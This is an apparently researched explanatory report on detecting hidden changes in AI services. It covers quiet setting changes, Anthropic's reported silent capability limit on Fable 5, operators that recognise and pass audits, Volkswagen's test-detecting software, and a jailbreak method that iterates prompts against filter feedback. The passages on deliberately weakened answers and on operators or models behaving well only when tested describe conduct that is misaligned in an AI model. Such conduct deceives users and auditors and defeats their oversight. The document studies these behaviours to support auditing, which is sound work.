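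### Pooling audits across organisations

A single auditor may have too few realistic prompts to detect such effects. Hospitals and employers have many, but they are often confidential. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that organisations test a model with their own queries and share only the counts. They measure *demographic parity*, the difference between the rates at which two groups get a positive decision. If an organisation sends A queries about one group and B about the other, and a and b of them get a positive decision, the difference is

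a/A − b/B.

The organisations add up their counts before calculating the rates, because averaging their separate results can be badly misleading. In this invented example, two employers use the same model to screen job applications:

| | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | −10 points |
| Employer Y | 2 of 10 | 30 of 100 | −10 points |
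| Together | 82 of 110 | 39 of 110 | +39 points |

Each employer finds that the model favours group 2, but group 1 has a much higher acceptance rate in the combined figures. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens here because most of group 1 applied to X, where the model accepted most people, and most of group 2 applied to Y, where it rejected most.

Biswas and colleagues treat the combined figure as the correct one, since a single auditor with all the applications would get the same result. The figure correctly describes how many people in each group the model accepts, but it doesn't show that the model treats similar applications differently, because the applications to Y may have been weaker. The comparisons within each employer are a better test of that, for the same reason that NANO compared users within strata.

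Matched pairs avoid the problem because they compare each task only with another version of itself. Ten organisations could each test 20 confidential tasks and report how many failed in only the first version and how many failed in only the second. The totals could be the same 22 and 8 as in the worked example, and no organisation would have to reveal a task.

Any such scheme depends on honest counts. In one experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Twenty honest auditors measured this gap correctly, but when two dishonest auditors joined them and invented their figures, the model appeared fair. Discarding unusual reports does not solve this, because it would also discard honest ones, such as those from a hospital with unusual patients.

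Their system, AUDITOPUS, instead compares each auditor with its own past. Auditors send a fixed number of queries in each round, so nobody can overwhelm the rest with one enormous report. The system checks three things in each new report: the mix of the two groups, and the rate of positive decisions in each. It calculates how many standard deviations each of these lies from the auditor's earlier reports, takes the largest as S, and gives the new report a weight of

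1/(1 + S)².

AUDITOPUS gives a report three standard deviations from the auditor's previous pattern one-sixteenth the weight of a report that fits the pattern perfectly. With 23% of auditors dishonest, the error in the estimated difference stayed between 2 and 5 percentage points, compared with up to 26 for standard methods of discarding outliers. Even with 49% dishonest, AUDITOPUS never passed a very or moderately unfair model as fair. Nearly fair models were harder to judge, because false reports can change the verdict by shifting the estimate slightly.

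The method was tested against attackers who keep adjusting their figures to cancel out the honest reports, and it detects them because their figures change from one report to the next. An auditor who invented one set of rates at the start and repeated it in every round would look consistent, so the comparison with past reports would not detect the lie. The limit on queries per round would still restrict the damage.

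## Faults, experiments and deliberate limits that AI companies confirmed

A matched test can show that a service treats two requests differently, but the tester rarely learns why. In a few recent cases, the AI company later explained that software faults had caused poor answers or that new settings had changed the service. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was deliberately weakening certain answers without telling the people who received them.

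### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems at first looked like normal variation but came from three separate faults. One was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

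The routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. This is the peak for one fault and one model, so it doesn't measure the share of all answers that were poor.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, gives the dates of the repair. On 12 September Anthropic added an older model, Claude Opus 3, to the list of models affected by the second fault. Ten minutes later it reported that it had identified the causes and deployed a mitigation for each. It closed the incident on 17 September, after publishing an engineering postmortem.

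The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. A company can easily miss a routing error if it evaluates a model by sending questions straight to a server, because those questions never pass through the faulty router. Overlapping faults also produce complaints that don't match, since one user sees odd characters and another sees weak reasoning.

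An outside tester could have found the odd characters most easily. If the model never produced them without the fault and produced them in one answer in a thousand with it, about 1,600 queries would give an 80% chance of seeing at least one. The routing error would have been harder to detect. If misrouted requests succeeded 70% of the time and the rest 80%, misrouting 16% of all requests would lower the average success rate by 1.6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the tester would need about 10,100 answers from the worst hour and as many from before the fault.

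Comparing two accounts would not have revealed the faults if they affected both equally. But if a router kept sending each account to the same server, one of two identical accounts could get worse answers for days, even though the company had no rule targeting that account. Someone comparing a relay with Anthropic's official endpoint could also have wrongly blamed the relay if the official endpoint's answers came from faulty servers and the relay's came from healthy ones.

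Heavy demand caused none of the three faults, according to Briefly. Outsiders can't confirm this directly, but they could test the rival explanation, that a company lowers quality to save capacity, by checking whether answers get worse at busy hours. Li and colleagues looked for throttling by time of day in the same way.

### Claude Code and its default settings

Early in 2026, Anthropic received many complaints about Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the complaints came after the company quietly rolled out changes that developers said had made the tool worse.

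In the forum post *Has anyone else noticed Opus 4.6 getting worse at coding tasks?*, one user proposed a cause. Claude Opus 4.6 writes out reasoning before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much. The user wrote that the default effort had dropped from high to medium on 3 March, and that a feature called adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, left some answers at medium effort with no reasoning. Goldman's report supports the claim that Anthropic made quiet changes, but not this user's explanation.

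The evidence in the post is uneven. Opus 4.6 failed one prompt five times out of five, while version 4.5 passed it every time. Chance would rarely produce this split (p = 0.008), but the comparison covers only one prompt and two different models, not the same model before and after the change. The user also cited BridgeBench, which tests how often models make things up. Opus 4.6 had earlier scored 83.3% accuracy on it, and later had a fabrication rate of 33%. If each run had 30 questions, this could mean a drop from 25 right answers to 20 (p = 0.23).

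The third and better piece of evidence comes from an executive at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 sessions and measured a 67% drop in reasoning. If the standard deviation of reasoning per session is about equal to the average, around 20 sessions from each period are enough to detect a drop that large, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the programmers might have given the tool different work in the two periods, and more sessions would not correct for that.

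A user who can set the effort level by hand can run a cleaner test by sending the same tasks at the default level and at high effort, in random order. If the answers are worse only at the default, the default is the cause, and only users who left the setting alone are affected.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI shortened the context window of its model GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its coding tool. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The 272K Reality* that the limit was 372,000 tokens from the model's preview on 26 June and 272,000 from 13 July. Codex makes 95% of the window usable, so the usable window shrank by 27%, from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. OpenAI's specification for the model lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens.

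The limit can be found without statistics because it appears in a catalogue of models that OpenAI's servers send to Codex. On 18 July OpenAI confirmed the new figure in its release notes and described it as a correction. The lower limit applied to everyone who used the model in Codex, but it mattered only in long sessions, which Codex compacts (replaces with a summary) when they outgrow the context window. OpenAI charges twice as much for input above 272,000 input tokens, so Vaughan concludes that the limit exists for billing reasons, which the matching numbers make plausible but don't prove.

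Codex also became slower in the same week. One user's requests took 18 seconds on average on 12 July and 59 seconds on 19 July. The slowest tenth took more than 33 seconds on the first date and more than 154 on the second. Vaughan blames a surge in demand and the extra work of compacting sessions. These are guesses, and a before-and-after comparison can't test them because too much changed at once:

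- On 9 July GPT-5.6 became generally available.
- On 12 July Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced that the company was temporarily removing a five-hour usage limit and resetting users' allowances. In the same notice, which Willison (2026) quotes, he said OpenAI was rolling out changes to make Sol "more efficient across the board". He promised figures for their effect later.
- On 13 July the context window shrank.

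Users could have separated some of these causes by sending the same short prompt every hour. A short prompt doesn't fill the context window, so if responses to it also slowed down, compaction of the user's session was not the reason. A second model is a useful control. According to Vaughan, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra slowed down less than Sol. If the same users saw this over the same connections, their networks can't explain the difference between the models.

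### Experiments, versions and settings

Companies also test models on some of their users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, mentions A/B tests that the company ran before release. Anthropic analysed 40,000 conversations per model in Claude Code and another 40,000 per model on its website. Because A/B tests assign users at random, a tester with only one account of each type could mistake the assignment for a rule that treats account types differently, as nearly happened with Expedia.

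Sometimes two versions of a model share one name. OpenAI disclosed in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that on 6 August 2026 it put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version in Codex. A tester who compared the two products that day would have found a real difference, and the explanation was already public.

The software around a model can matter even more than the version. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, Sol scored about three times as high on a set of puzzles, while writing only a sixth as much, when this software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long sessions. A website and an API can therefore perform very differently even if both run the same model and neither has a rule that disadvantages anyone.

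Scores can also differ by smaller amounts when test conditions match. Anthropic ran GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, and got 83%. The test's maintainers got 81% with the same surrounding software and effort setting. Anthropic also found that one program for running the tasks hit time limits 2.7 times as often as another, which lowers a model's score for reasons unrelated to its answers.

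A tester who sees worse answers can narrow down the cause with a few comparisons:

| Comparison | Routing fault | Lower default effort | Experiment on users | Limit on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical accounts | Same, unless each stays on its own server | Same | Different if they are in different groups | Same |
| Default effort and high effort | Fault affects both | Only the default is worse | Depends on what the company is trying out | Limit affects both |
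| Two equally hard topics | Usually both worse | Usually both worse | Usually both worse | Only one is worse |

The last row is the least reliable because quantization can hurt programming more than general text, as it may have done at Groq, and a fault can affect tasks just as unevenly.

### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a limit that applied to one topic. The original section 1.5 of the system card, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes in full, described measures to make the model less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were pretraining software (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of machine learning chips.

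Anthropic wrote that it worried about helping other developers build similarly dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work against developers who ignored the terms.

The card listed three possible methods. *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives. *Steering vectors* are sets of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it. With any of them, Fable 5 itself would still answer, and the user would not be told.

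Anthropic forecast that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but nobody outside the company could check these figures. Even if they were right, the limit could still affect a few customers heavily. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect 30% of their requests.

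The limit became known because Anthropic disclosed it, though not prominently. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and promised to tell users whenever one took effect. The announcement left out the fourth category, which appeared only in the 319-page card. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent measures of this kind. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the passage the damaging part of the safety story.

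Protests began within hours. Late on 10 June, Anthropic said it would make the limit visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). From then on, Anthropic handled these requests like those in the other three categories. Its apps visibly switched to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API refused the requests by default.

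Some press reports confused the two versions. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers found that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. But according to the original card, the model would not fall back to another one, and the critics were responding to the card, not to a measurement. The mistake is easier to make now because Anthropic replaced the passage on 11 June. The current card mentions only that the first version modified the model's capabilities while it ran. The original wording survives in quotations, for example in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

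### Whether an outside test could have found it

A tester who did not know the topic would have had almost no chance of detecting the limit, because random requests would rarely have triggered it. A tester who suspected the topic could have used Opus 4.8 as a control. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 solved 80% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. Suppose each model would normally do as well on problems about training language models as on SWE-bench Pro, but the hidden limit cut Fable's success rate on them to 70%. Fable's lead over Opus would then shrink from about 11 points to about 1.

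A tester would need about 625 problems of each kind for each model, or 2,500 attempts in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. Each attempt could be a long programming job that the tester also has to grade. Even a positive result could mean instead that Fable 5 had learned less about this kind of work in training. A trusted partner with access to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, could have used that model as a better control, provided that Anthropic had not applied the limit there too.

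Even a frequent intervention can be hard to detect from test scores alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5's visible filters passed 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8, a fallback that its notices reveal immediately. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall and Mythos 5 scored 88%. With 445 attempts each, the p-value for this difference is about 0.11 if the attempts are independent, so a tester who saw only the scores could not rule out chance.

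A silent limit can also have side effects that users notice. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of one such limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that looked like distress. The company monitored this during development and found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched. An outside tester might therefore have been able to detect a prototype but not the launched version.

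Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that the silent version lasted less than two days before Anthropic announced the change, and that on 12 June the company suspended all access to Fable 5 after a US government export-control directive. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reports that the model was back by 8 July.

Anyone who saved answers from the first two days could send the same prompts again and note which ones the visible filter now catches. If the saved answers to those prompts are worse than Fable's usual work on equally hard problems, the silent limit may be the reason. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have changed which prompts the filter catches when it changed how it handles them.

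### The argument over silence

The argument for silent safeguards is that visible ones help attackers get around them. Many automated attacks send a prompt, check whether the filter reacts, alter the prompt and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that improves its prompts according to whether Anthropic's filters flag them. With a visible notice, the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked. If the answer gets only slightly worse, the attacker has to judge its quality, which takes longer and is less reliable.

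If an attacker can detect a limit only by grading hundreds of answers, an honest auditor has to do the same work. Keeping the limit secret to protect the filter therefore also shields the company from scrutiny.

One commenter on the post doubted that silence would stop a determined government, which could study the weakened answers for a few hours and then treat them as refusals. Another replied that people who had never seen the model's full ability in this field might not recognise a weakened answer. The reply is convincing if the weakening is mild and the attacker has no control for comparison. But a rival laboratory can run 2,500 attempts more easily than most customers can, so ordinary users would probably take longer to detect the weakening than the developers Anthropic was most worried about.

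The post's author also wondered why Anthropic did not silently limit help with hacking, where the danger seemed greater. For example, Fable 5 could pretend to search a program for security flaws and report only trivial ones. But this would mislead a company checking its own software as well as an attacker, which may be a reason not to do it.

The main argument against a silent filter is that users can't report false positives they can't see. Anthropic's filters had often flagged harmless requests, and the author says users' complaints helped make them more precise. A silent filter removes those complaints and much of the pressure to improve. The company could also widen the filter unnoticed, because users who saw worse answers could not tell a broader limit from an ordinary decline in quality. This concern is realistic because users also saw a decline during the faults of 2025 and had to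 wait for Anthropic to explain it.

Limiting a model without notifying users also damages trust well beyond the 0.03% of requests. The author's friends in AI safety research could not tell whether their work would trigger the limit and were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Understanding AI quotes Lambert as writing that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Other critics objected to the limit whether or not it was visible. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others.

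Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives with the visible limit while it refined the filters. This may be partly because a visible filter has to catch more borderline requests, since attackers can now work out what triggers it, but the company had also prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner. One commenter on the post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good, and the commenter wrote that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

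## Operators that recognise the test

The tests described so far assume that the operator treats a probe like any other request of its kind. An operator that can tell probes from ordinary requests can treat the probes well without changing how it treats ordinary users, so the tester measures a service that those users don't get.

### What recognition does to a test's errors

When an operator recognises a test, the test loses power, but its false positive rate does not rise, because an operator that treats everyone alike has no reason to favour the probes.

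Take again the auditor who sends 290 queries from each of two types of account to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%. Suppose the operator recognises some of the queries from the suspected accounts and answers those as well as it answers the controls:

| Share of probes recognised | Average success rate of the probes | Chance that the test reports a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 80% |
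| 50% | 75% | 30% |
| 80% | 78% | 9% |
| 100% | 80% | 5% |

In the last row, the test reports a difference only by chance, and more queries would not help. An operator can reach this point just by identifying the auditor's account or internet address, which lets it recognise every query from that source.

A null result is also weaker evidence when the operator can recognise probes. If both types of account succeed 80% of the time, the auditor can normally rule out a drop in the success rate of more than about 6.5 points. But if the operator recognised 80% of the probes, the same result is compatible with a drop of more than 30 points for ordinary users. The auditor rarely knows how many probes the operator recognised, so they usually cannot correct for this. A positive result is still valid evidence of a difference, and the real difference may be larger than the measured one.

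### Whitelisted test servers

An internet provider can recognise a Glasnost test by the server's address. If it puts the address on a whitelist, a list of traffic that its equipment leaves alone, the BitTorrent flow and the control run at the same speed and Glasnost detects nothing. Dischinger and colleagues foresaw this and published the server's code so that anyone could run a server. Several people and companies offered to host one. But a provider can find any server that users can find, and the researchers conceded that a determined provider could keep its whitelist up to date.

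They relied on deterrence for such providers. They doubted that many would make the effort, because getting caught would bring intense scrutiny from regulators and badly damage a provider's reputation. Their example, Comcast, is weaker than they thought, because the FCC imposed no fine and a court later vacated the FCC's order.

The argument compares what an operator gains by hiding, G, with what it expects to lose. If exposure would cost L and has a probability of p, hiding does not pay when

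pL > G.

Dischinger and colleagues argued that L is large. That deters nobody who believes that p is close to zero.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is a good test of the argument because its loss was enormous. The company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected official tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants.

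In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, instead put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes through Californian cities, highways and hills. Their report did not name the cars, but Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, later identified them:

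| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official test (limit: 0.044 grams per km) | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | not measured | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

Thompson and colleagues addressed several other explanations. They checked the portable instruments against the laboratory's on the Passat, and a scan of all three cars found no faults. They started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so the road results should have been better. The BMW met the limit on most of the routes, which showed that a diesel car could do so.

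But the BMW also exceeded the limit in the hills, and the Passat stayed within it at a steady speed on flat highway. Driving conditions so affected emissions that the gap between laboratory and road did not prove that anyone had cheated. The researchers confined their conclusions to the three cars. Proof came on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, when Volkswagen engineers admitted using the software.

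The road study had a budget of about $69,000. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The company puts the total cost at more than €30 billion ($34 billion) (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*).

Neither the threat of such a loss nor earlier cases deterred Volkswagen. In 1974 the EPA sued the company over similar devices, and Volkswagen settled for $120,000. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines paid more than a billion dollars over software that let trucks pass the federal test and then emit up to three times the limit on the highway, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

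A low chance of exposure could explain this. A gain of $1 billion is worth risking a loss of $34 billion if the chance of exposure is below about 3%. The cars passed the official test. The International Council on Clean Transportation sponsored the study that exposed them because it wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, not to look for cheats.

The Volkswagen case shows that a heavy penalty is not enough when the operator expects to pass every test, and that somebody also has to measure behaviour in ordinary use. In September 2015 the EPA began screening for software that recognises a test. Carder and colleagues proposed more on-road measurements and "surprise" test patterns that carmakers could not prepare for. One case cannot show how often deterrence works, because there is no scandal to record when a company is deterred.

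### Substitute models that pass audits

An AI company that sells one model and serves another has a similar reason to recognise audits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how tests for model substitution hold up against an operator that tries to pass them. They considered four strategies:

- *Quantization*: the operator serves a lower-precision version of the advertised model, whose answers are hard to tell from the original's.
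- *Random substitution*: it sends only some requests to the substitute, perhaps fewer when the queries look like an audit.
- *Benchmark evasion*: it recognises well-known test questions and answers them with the advertised model.
- *Limited disclosure*: it withholds information that a test needs, such as the probabilities of tokens.

Most text-only tests failed to detect quantization alone. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of four models were only 48.7% to 51.7% accurate at identifying whether an answer came from the original or a quantized version, which is no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models and about 80% accurate at distinguishing large and small models from the same family. A classifier may therefore miss a subtle substitution even if it can detect a crude one.

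Asking the models to identify themselves worked even less well. They named their family and developer but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity made even the family name unreliable.

Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues' method for comparing answers, rarely detected 8-bit versions of smaller models. Its power stayed below 20%, and was usually close to 5%, even when every answer came from the quantized version. It did better on models with 70 billion parameters, but its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false positive rate, when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized version.

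Benchmark scores barely changed after quantization. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the large Llama 3 model scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. To detect that difference with 80% power, an auditor would need about 247,000 answers from each version. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the quantized version scored higher. The small Llama 3 did lose accuracy in mathematics, from 20.4% to 15.2%, but an operator that does not disclose its temperature setting can blame a lower score on the temperature.

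Exact comparison has the opposite problem of accusing too many services. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services running two open-weight models, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. None of the answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, so a tester who required exact matches would have accused every service.

The researchers considered token probabilities the strongest evidence a software test can use, because even small changes to a model alter them. They checked how much the probabilities vary between chips and software versions, but did not measure how often a test based on them would catch a substituted model. The tester also needs a copy of the model, and the operator has to reveal the probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven services they surveyed, including Anthropic's and Amazon's, revealed none.

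Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test worked reliably against a determined operator, and that hardware attestation offered the most robust protection. Their experiments support this conclusion best for quantization and random substitution. They argued that benchmark evasion would defeat any test with known questions, but they did not build a system that recognises audits. Their work therefore doesn't show how often an operator could recognise an audit, or how many ordinary users the operator would mistake for auditors.

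Newer tests can detect smaller shares of diverted requests, but their estimates describe only the queries the auditor sent. Suppose an operator diverts 30% of ordinary requests to a substitute model, but recognises 80% of an auditor's requests and diverts none of those. Only 6% of the auditor's requests then go to the substitute. Even if IRIS, which estimates the routing fraction, measured this share perfectly, its estimate would be only a fifth of the rate for ordinary customers.

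### Guarantees against a later change

An operator can also behave well during an audit and change its model afterwards. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked which queries would limit the effect of such a change. They studied models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and measured the difference between two groups' acceptance rates.

Suppose a lender accepts nobody from group 1, and group 2 has 200 possible applicants. An auditor picks 100 of the 200 at random and finds that the lender accepts 50, so the estimated difference in acceptance rates is 50 percentage points. After the audit, the lender can reject the other 100, which makes the true difference 25 points, or accept them all, which makes it 75, without contradicting any answer the auditor has already received.

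The auditor can do much better if they know what kind of rule the lender uses. If the lender accepts everyone above a certain income and nobody below it, the auditor can rank the 200 applicants by income and query the middle one. The answer shows which half contains the cut-off, and the auditor repeats the step in that half. Eight queries are enough to determine all 200 decisions. The lender cannot then change any of them without contradicting an answer or adopting a different kind of rule.

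In general, let μ(h) be the difference between the groups under model h, and μ̂ the auditor's estimate. The audit is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h that belongs to the known class and agrees with all the answers so far. The guarantee covers every change the lender could make, including ones that nobody has thought of. It assumes that the auditor knows the class of models and the mix of applicants, and that the lender never changes an answer it has given. The auditor can check the last point by asking again.

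Yan and Zhang found a method that needs the fewest queries in the worst case, but proved that choosing those queries is computationally intractable. They also designed a more practical method that needs somewhat more queries.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) showed that if a model's known class is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, an auditor can infer nothing from one answer about the others, and no choice of queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. In their experiments with common types of model, the more flexible ones were also harder to audit robustly. Modern AI systems are very flexible, so knowing their general design would give an auditor little protection.

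Researchers continue to study simpler properties and more groups. For example, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) measures fairness without reconstructing the model, using queries that contain one person from each protected group.

### Private knowledge as a check

Yan and Zhang's guarantee does not cover an operator that runs one model for the auditor and another for everyone else. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied the hardest version of that case for the auditor, in which the operator recognises every audit query and sees them all before it answers any.

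The auditor has a private set of cases with known correct answers, and checks whether the operator's answers are fair and whether they contain more errors than a good model would make. An operator that changes its answers to look fair will usually turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

For example, a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in the other. To look fair, it has to change at least 20 answers. Suppose its real model makes 30 errors in these 200 cases and the auditor tolerates up to 40. If all 20 changed answers were correct before, the lender makes 50 errors and the auditor catches it. If 10 of the changes correct earlier errors, the total stays at 30 and the lender passes.

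The auditor has to keep the test cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an operator that knows what the auditor will accept can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Operators can exploit public benchmarks in the same way.

With private cases, the auditor can calculate in advance the chance of catching a manipulated model. The chance depends on the number of queries, how many errors the auditor tolerates, and how far the correct answers are from equal acceptance rates. If the correct answers already give equal acceptance rates, making the model fair moves its answers no further from the correct ones, and the chance is zero.

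The calculation assumes that all models within the error limit are equally likely and that every honest operator stays within that limit. The second assumption rules out false positives by definition. In practice, an honest operator with a poor model could exceed the limit, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the operator of manipulation.

The researchers tried this on models that classified photographs of celebrities or predicted whether people in Minnesota had jobs. Operators could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which was often nearly all of the unfairness in the original model. When the task was to recognise a smile, which models do accurately, the amount an operator could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 queries. In the other three settings, an operator could still hide some unfairness after 5,000 queries.

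### Five defences

Neither theory gives a chatbot auditor a ready-made guarantee, so most practical defences try to make probes harder to recognise or to find out whether those probes got special treatment.

| Defence | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-looking queries | Giving up some of the most revealing questions | The account or pattern of use may identify the auditor |
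| Many real users' accounts | Recruiting people and protecting their privacy | Users differ in ways that are hard to control |
| Unpredictable timing | Spreading the audit over weeks or months | No help if the operator recognises each query |
| Replay of past requests | Storing the answers and paying for the queries again | The operator can preserve old answers and change the rest |
| Comparison with ordinary use | Collecting a record of what users receive | Test and use may differ for honest reasons |

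An operator could easily notice hundreds of requests for coin flips. The Rank-based Uniformity Test avoids this by sending each ordinary-looking prompt only once. Even then, the model may detect that a prompt is a test.

Using real people's accounts makes it harder for an operator to recognise both the auditor and the query. But *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) points out that researchers need a varied group of people who agree to install tracking software, and cannot easily control when each person searches or how the service personalises the results. NANO's passive data collection was also harder to recognise than probes, but confounders were a problem there too.

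The timing of an audit matters most when the operator knows it is coming. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, regulators currently have to notify platforms in advance, which gives a platform time to prepare. If a platform behaves well only in the announced week, an unannounced test in a random week of the year has a 51 in 52 chance of falling in a week when it behaves badly. Random timing doesn't help if the operator recognises the auditor's account, because it can then pass the test in any week by treating that account well.

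Replaying the auditor's questions takes little effort and catches an operator that simply switches models after the audit. For a chatbot, the auditor has to ask each question many times and compare the distributions of answers, and an ordinary update may also cause a mismatch.

One defence is to compare a system's behaviour under test with its behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was exposed. Li and colleagues did something similar on American mobile networks by streaming from the real Netflix and YouTube apps as well as running Wehe's replays. Regulators can compare the interface a platform gives to auditors with the one its users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) cites studies of TikTok and Meta that found discrepancies this way. The comparison is reliable only if the platform does not also recognise the auditor on the ordinary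 interface.

A discrepancy does not prove manipulation either. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists several layers between a model and its user that could cause a discrepancy, including search, tools, personalisation and later changes to the answer. Outsiders cannot switch these layers off one at a time to find the cause.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by replaying requests from real accounts. Suppose 300 users each donate a recent request and the answer they received. The auditor sends the same requests from a test account through the same app within the hour, and graders compare each pair without knowing which answer is which. If the user's answer is worse in 40 pairs, the auditor's is worse in 20 and the rest are equal, the p-value is about 0.014. The operator may be favouring the auditor, but the users' stored memories or cheaper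 subscriptions could also explain the gap. The auditor should therefore match the subscriptions and ask users to switch memory off before they make the requests they donate.

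## Evidence that only the operator can supply

Suppose a chatbot recommends one accounting program more often than its rivals, and an auditor has ruled out chance and every confounder they can think of. The auditor still may not be able to tell from the answers alone whether the operator trained the model to prefer that program, gave it a hidden instruction, or added a rule that changes the answers as the model writes them.

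### Two mechanisms with identical answers

In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves that different systems can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose a model would recommend program A in 40% of answers, B in 40% and C in 20%. The operator adds a rule that multiplies these probabilities by 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, so customers see A in 60% of answers, B in 30% and C in 10%. Another operator adds no rule but trains its model to recommend the programs in the same proportions. No one can tell the two services apart by querying them, no matter how many times they try.

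The same method works for whole vocabularies. If the model gives the next word w probability P(w) and the operator wants Q(w), the rule multiplies P(w) by Q(w)/P(w). This requires only that the model already gives a nonzero probability to every word the operator wants to use.

This limit applies to an auditor who has only the answers. Response times, token probabilities or a public copy of the model may reveal the mechanism. The paper is also purely conceptual. Camargo describes how a company could sell influence over a chatbot's recommendations without labelling it as advertising, but reports no evidence that any major provider does so.

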